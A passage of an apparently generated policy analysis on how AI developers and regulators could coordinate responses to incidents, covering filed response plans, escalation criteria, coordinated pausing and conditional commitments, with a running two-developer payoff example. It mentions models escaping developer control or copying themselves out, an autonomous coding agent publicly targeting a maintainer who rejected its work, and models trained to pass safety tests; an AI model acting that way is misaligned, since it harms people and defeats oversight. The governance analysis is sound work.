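| **Fukushima, March 2011** | Japanese authorities | None | None between countries | Governments chose different measures |
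| **Domain name flaw, 2008** | The researcher and the suppliers | 8 July | Release a fix | Suppliers acted together |
| **WannaCry weakness, 2017** | Microsoft and the health service | None enforced | Install the fix | Many organisations did nothing |

The five cases differ too much in their stakes to establish which feature matters most. Still, a prominent announcer with legal authority was not enough to produce a joint response in 2020, and regulators managed one without such an announcer in 2019. In the only case where rivals acted simultaneously, they had already agreed on the action and the date. The AI proposals are meant to settle such details in advance.

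### Response plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and in a standard format, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between them. It could publish the scenarios while restricting access to the plans.

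The check for conflicts could be the most valuable part for A and B. Suppose A files a plan to suspend a training method if B suspends it, and B files the same plan with the names reversed. Both plans are honest and feasible, but neither takes effect because each company is waiting for the other to act first. A reviewer who compares the plans can ask each company to tie its suspension to an outside trigger instead, such as a severity level announced by an evaluator.

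Mengesha thinks transparency may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitment. This is plausible in a coordination game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would need other incentives. The proposal includes rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

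Suppose that, in the running example, A forfeits a bond b if it keeps training after its trigger is met, whatever B does. If A gains nothing privately from B's suspension, the confidence A needs at s = 4 that B will suspend falls from 60% to (6 − b)/10. A bond of 3 halves it to 30%, and a bond above 6 makes A suspend regardless of B. If A would gain 7 by continuing while B suspends, the required confidence is (6 − b)/3. A bond of 3 then has almost no effect, because A would have to be certain that B would suspend, but a bond of 5 lowers the requirement to 33%.

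Bonds also give companies a reason to file weak plans, because a developer that promises only to "review its safeguards" risks nothing. Mengesha expects some companies to file detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and suggests scoring plans and adjusting how often auditors visit. The basic version of the proposal needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary crisis.

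Exercises are rare so far. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About two-thirds had them for detecting and monitoring risks, and around 40% had them for responding to incidents. The report cites WHO's Polaris II exercise of April 2026 as a possible model. That exercise tested how information and staff would cross borders in an outbreak.

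A drill would show whether B's staff can stop a training run within a day and whether they know who may give the order. It would show less about whether B's executives would give that order a week before a product launch. A short, unannounced drill that interrupts some training would be better evidence of their willingness, because B would lose training time by taking part.

### Deciding what counts as an alarm

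A plan that starts at a certain severity needs someone to measure severity the same way each time. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses may be?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has yet been harmed.
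4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries might share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues a lower-level alert or discards it. The two levels would help with the false alarms that result when an authority forwards every near miss to developers, because recipients could study alerts and act on escalations.

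Unlike California's law, the third criterion would have covered the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It might also have covered the warning of 27 June, depending on how much control a developer must lose to meet it. The test cases suggest a narrow reading, since the criteria produced only an alert when an autonomous coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

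Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used an AI coding tool. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced around 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one incident. Each image alone might have scored only 2 or 3 for severity, but the fourth criterion allowed an assessor to consider them together. Even then, the incident reached only level 3 in any one category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. That is hard to reconcile with the decision to escalate it, and two assessors might well have reached different answers.

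Grouping also matters for agent escapes. If A, B and C each saw one small escape caused by the same training method, a shared assessment could reveal a pattern that none of them could see alone, but the assessor would need data from all three companies. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. They consider this an argument for mandatory reporting.

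Some problems never stop, and an alarm that sounds all the time can't coordinate a response. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose developers together report an average of four minor escapes a month, occurring at random. An alarm set at nine or more would sound by chance about once every four years, so a month that reached nine would deserve attention. This method requires everyone to count escapes in the same way and enough past records to establish what is normal, and the AI industry doesn't yet meet either requirement.

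### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties the alarm to a specific joint response. When one model fails its tests, every developer with similar models stops training and releasing them, restricts access to versions already in use and stops publishing related research.

Alaga and Schuett think the version with a mutual auditor is the most promising of their four in the near term. The auditor would announce the warning, apply one standard to every developer's models, check which developers had paused and decide when they could resume. METR is present at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a step in this direction, but it has no power to order either company to pause.

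In an earlier survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme does not specify how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous or which models count as "similar". In the running example, the models are clearly similar because both developers use the same method. Real rivals keep their methods secret, and a developer that wanted to continue could argue that its own model was different.

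*Coordinated Pausing* warns that capabilities may jump when large training runs resume if developers keep improving their algorithms during a pause. A company could also trigger a pause for competitive reasons, to hold back its rivals if it is ahead or to gain time if it has fallen behind. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make this riskier for the company, since several teams would probably have to take part in the deception.

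Alaga and Schuett expect the scheme to create good incentives, because developers that want to avoid pauses will invest more in safety. But a developer can also avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly or by training its models to pass the tests. Health officials face the same problem when a country expects to suffer for reporting an outbreak. For AI, an outside auditor with its own private tests is a partial remedy. *Response to Coordinated pausing* objects that developers may worry about falling behind and will need a clear explanation of why the drawbacks of pausing are worth accepting.

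### Commitments that bind once enough others sign

In 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A conditional commitment removes the risk of pausing alone, because it binds nobody until enough others have signed.

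Suppose A and B can each sign a contract to suspend the method after a confirmed incident, and the contract takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 4 per real incident by signing and 0 by refusing, because the contract then binds neither of them. If B refuses, A gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore never worse for A than refusing, however little it trusts B.

The same is true if a developer would gain 7 by continuing while its rival suspends. A can't get that gain by refusing to sign, because B would not suspend either. A could still sign and then break the contract, so the contract needs a penalty of more than 3 and a way to find out whether a signatory has stopped. Anthropic has publicly offered to slow down if others verifiably do the same. Like the contract, the offer states a condition, but there is no document for its rivals to sign and no date on which they would all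 be bound.

Choosing how many signatures to require is harder with more developers. If all five must sign and each has a 90% chance of signing, the contract takes effect 59% of the time. If four are enough, the chance rises to 92%, but a developer that expects the other four to sign can stay out and benefit from their restraint. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of requiring too many. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several have refused. The nuclear notification convention needed only three states to join and took effect within weeks. A low number was probably enough because a state gains from hearing about accidents even if few others join.

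Competition law remains an obstacle to any such contract. Felstead also reports Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

### One design applied to A and B

Suppose a regulator publishes a bulletin after each serious incident, and each of two developers reads any given issue with probability 0.95. The bulletin gives a severity level that both developers have agreed to accept. Both have filed plans to suspend the training method at nine o'clock the following Monday if the level is high enough.

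The table starts from A's earlier estimates for separate reports. Suppose the filed plan raises the chance that B suspends over a serious incident from 80% to 90%.

| Arrangement | B has the warning | B treats it as serious | B then suspends | A's confidence in B | Value of suspending to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate reports** | 90% | 80% | 80% | 57.6% | −0.2 |
| **Bulletin with an agreed level** | 95% | 100% | 80% | 76.0% | 1.6 |
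| **Bulletin and filed plans** | 95% | 100% | 90% | 85.5% | 2.6 |

A needs 60%, so the bulletin alone is enough. The deadline removes any doubt about when to start and leaves time for the regulator to send a reminder. If a developer is as likely to read the reminder as the bulletin, the chance that it misses both falls to 0.25%. The regulator can ask for receipts and telephone any company that hasn't sent one. But neither developer's plan should depend on seeing the other's receipt, because that could restart the chain of confirmations from the electronic mail game.

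Without the reminder, the two developers suspend together in 90% of real incidents if both keep to their plans whenever they read the bulletin. In nearly 10%, one suspends alone. An exit rule would reduce the ground a lone developer loses, by letting A resume training if an evaluator can quickly confirm that B is still training. If this cuts A's loss from 10 to 5, the confidence it needs falls from 60% to 20%.

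The design does little about conflicting interests. If A would gain 3 by continuing while B suspends, A must be 85.7% confident that B will suspend before it does so too. The bulletin and plans give it 85.5%, so it would narrowly decide to wait. A bond of 1 would lower the requirement to 71%, and A would suspend. If A would gain 7, no bulletin or plan helps without a larger bond.

The design also gets weaker as the number of developers grows. If everyone must suspend, A has to be confident enough that all the others will. With four developers, A's confidence is 62% (0.855³), which is just enough, but with five it falls to 53%. The reminder raises that to 65%, and almost all of the remaining doubt is about whether rivals will keep their word.

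The developers have agreed to act on the regulator's rating, but the rating may be wrong about the danger, and filed plans make it easier for both developers to follow a mistake. A short first stage would reduce the loss from a false alarm. If the suspension ends after a few days unless an evaluator confirms the incident, each developer might lose only 0.5 instead of 2. The alarm would then be worth following if it is real more than a ninth of the time, instead of a third. A longer suspension should require better evidence than a short one.

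### Capture, non-members and states that will not join

Whoever writes the scenarios or sets the severity levels has considerable power over the industry. Mengesha warns that companies may try to narrow the range of threats considered, while officials may try to widen it to gain authority. Leading developers could also favour tests that their own models pass easily. Rotating panel members helps, but few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the companies being overseen. Publishing the scenarios and the reasons for each rating would at least let outsiders see when the rules had shifted to favour someone.

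False alarms do lasting as well as immediate damage, and Alaga and Schuett compare repeated warnings to the boy who cried wolf. The early response to COVID-19 suggests that warning too late is also harmful, since the Independent Panel thought WHO could have declared an emergency eight days sooner and could have advised countries to assume that the virus spread between people. An authority that fears embarrassment will tend to wait for certainty. Automatic triggers, such as a case of smallpox or the theft of model weights, are useful because they leave less room for hesitation, but they cover only dangers that somebody anticipated.

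A developer outside the scheme can make joint action less worthwhile for its members. Suppose its continued training lowers the value of a joint suspension to A and B from 4 to 2. Each would then need to be 80% confident that the other would suspend, which the bulletin and filed plans still make possible. If the value falls to 1, they would need 90% confidence and would both wait. A scheme can therefore work without a small developer that is far behind, but probably not without one of the leaders. Cloud providers could refuse computing power to non-members during a pause, but this would not affect a company with its own data centres.

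Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country, between two allies or in one sector, with procedures that others can adopt later. This would work well for notification and exercises, which are useful even to a small group. It is less promising for a costly suspension, which may not be worthwhile until the main rivals join.

Almost every country is a party to the health regulations, but the same rules no longer apply to all of them. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments that created the pandemic emergency. Seven of them needed their parliaments to approve the changes first, and are expected to withdraw their objections once that happens. The United States and three others appear to have objected mainly because they saw the amendments as a threat to their sovereignty. An international AI alarm that could stop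 the most valuable projects in those countries would face at least as much resistance.
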